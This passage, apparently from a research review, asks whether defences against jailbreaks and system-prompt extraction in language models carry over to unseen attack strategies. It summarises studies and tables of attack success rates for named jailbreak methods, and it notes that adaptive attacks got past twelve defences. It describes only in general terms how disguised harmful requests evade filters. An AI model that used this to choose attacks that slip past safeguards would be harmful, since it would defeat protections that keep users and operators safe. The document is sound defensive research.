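Near-perfect transfer is possible on narrower tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attacks meant to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Its detector was trained on three of four attack families at a time and caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the fourth, with no false alarms. All four families are used to extract the same information, so a detector that recognises this goal may not need to recognise the strategy.

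*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) tests a defence against four types of jailbreak built from operations that the defence was not given in advance. Training on some attack methods generalised well to unfamiliar jailbreaks, while training on others helped less. The paper suggests that deeper similarities in meaning between attacks may explain the difference. If so, the defence depends on new attacks having something in common with those used in training.

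### Can a generator move beyond its examples?

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest text equivalent of CDMA. It trained a language model on 600 pairs of plain and disguised requests, then trained six further versions in turn, each to write text that differed from the earlier versions' output but kept the harmful intent. It measured the difference with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Training for difference encourages the generator to leave its training distribution, and CDMA had no such objective.

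They used the generated text to train other models to refuse, then tested those models against five published attack methods. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B. The simple rewrites are disguised requests written by a model without the special training, and HH-Golden is an existing safety dataset.

| Training data | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | TAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
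| No extra training | 6% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 100% |
| Simple rewrites | 4% | 10% | 82% | 30% | 98% |
| HH-Golden | 0% | 10% | 36% | 14% | 24% |
| Generated attacks | 0% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 78% |

The generated attacks worked far better than simple rewrites against GPTFuzzer and TAP, so pushing the generator away from its earlier output seems to have helped. Against ReNeLLM, they were much less useful than HH-Golden, which contradicts the paper's claim that they did best against every attack. The gains also varied by model, and on Qwen2.5 the generated attacks lowered GPTFuzzer's success only from 100% to 90%.

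It is unclear how many of these five attacks count as new strategies. Liu, Sheng and colleagues designed their training pairs to imitate hand-made disguises, and they cite ReNeLLM as an attack that uses such disguises. Their method helped least against ReNeLLM even though that attack resembles the training data, so it may be hard to predict from a description which attacks a generator will prepare a model for. Distance between embeddings is also weak evidence of a new strategy, since changing a story's setting could move the embedding without changing the strategy.

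### Training without any jailbreaks

A defence trained only on plain harmful requests is a useful control, because any success it has against jailbreaks can't come from attack examples in its training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports this comparison for a defence that adjusts some of a language model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different places in a text.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected, average | Harmless requests allowed |
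|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Computer-optimised jailbreaks only | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% |

Adding jailbreaks to the training data made almost no difference on average, though the defence could still be weak against a particular strategy. It probably learned to recognise harmful intent, which the protected model could already detect in most disguised requests. Similarly, the choice of training attack mattered little in most tests of Zhang and colleagues' image restorers.

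Peng and colleagues found a much larger benefit from generated attacks, but they tested on variants of the attacks their generator had imitated. The two results are compatible if generated jailbreaks mainly help against strategies they resemble, while training on harmful content provides much of the protection against others. The three-copy comparison suggested for image restorers could test this. One guard would be trained on plain requests, one on generated attacks from five strategies, and one on generated attacks from all six. All three would then be tested on attacks from the sixth strategy.

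*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also uses no written jailbreaks. It simulates the internal activations that a jailbreak would produce and trains a correction for them. Activations are continuous, so the method can make small changes impossible with tokens, much as Wong and Kolter searched a space of codes instead of pixels. The paper reports consistent robustness across six jailbreak families, comparable to earlier defences. None of those families supplied training examples, so the strategies were new to the defence, though all had already been published.

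Adaptive attacks are a problem for text defences too. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues used them to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks.
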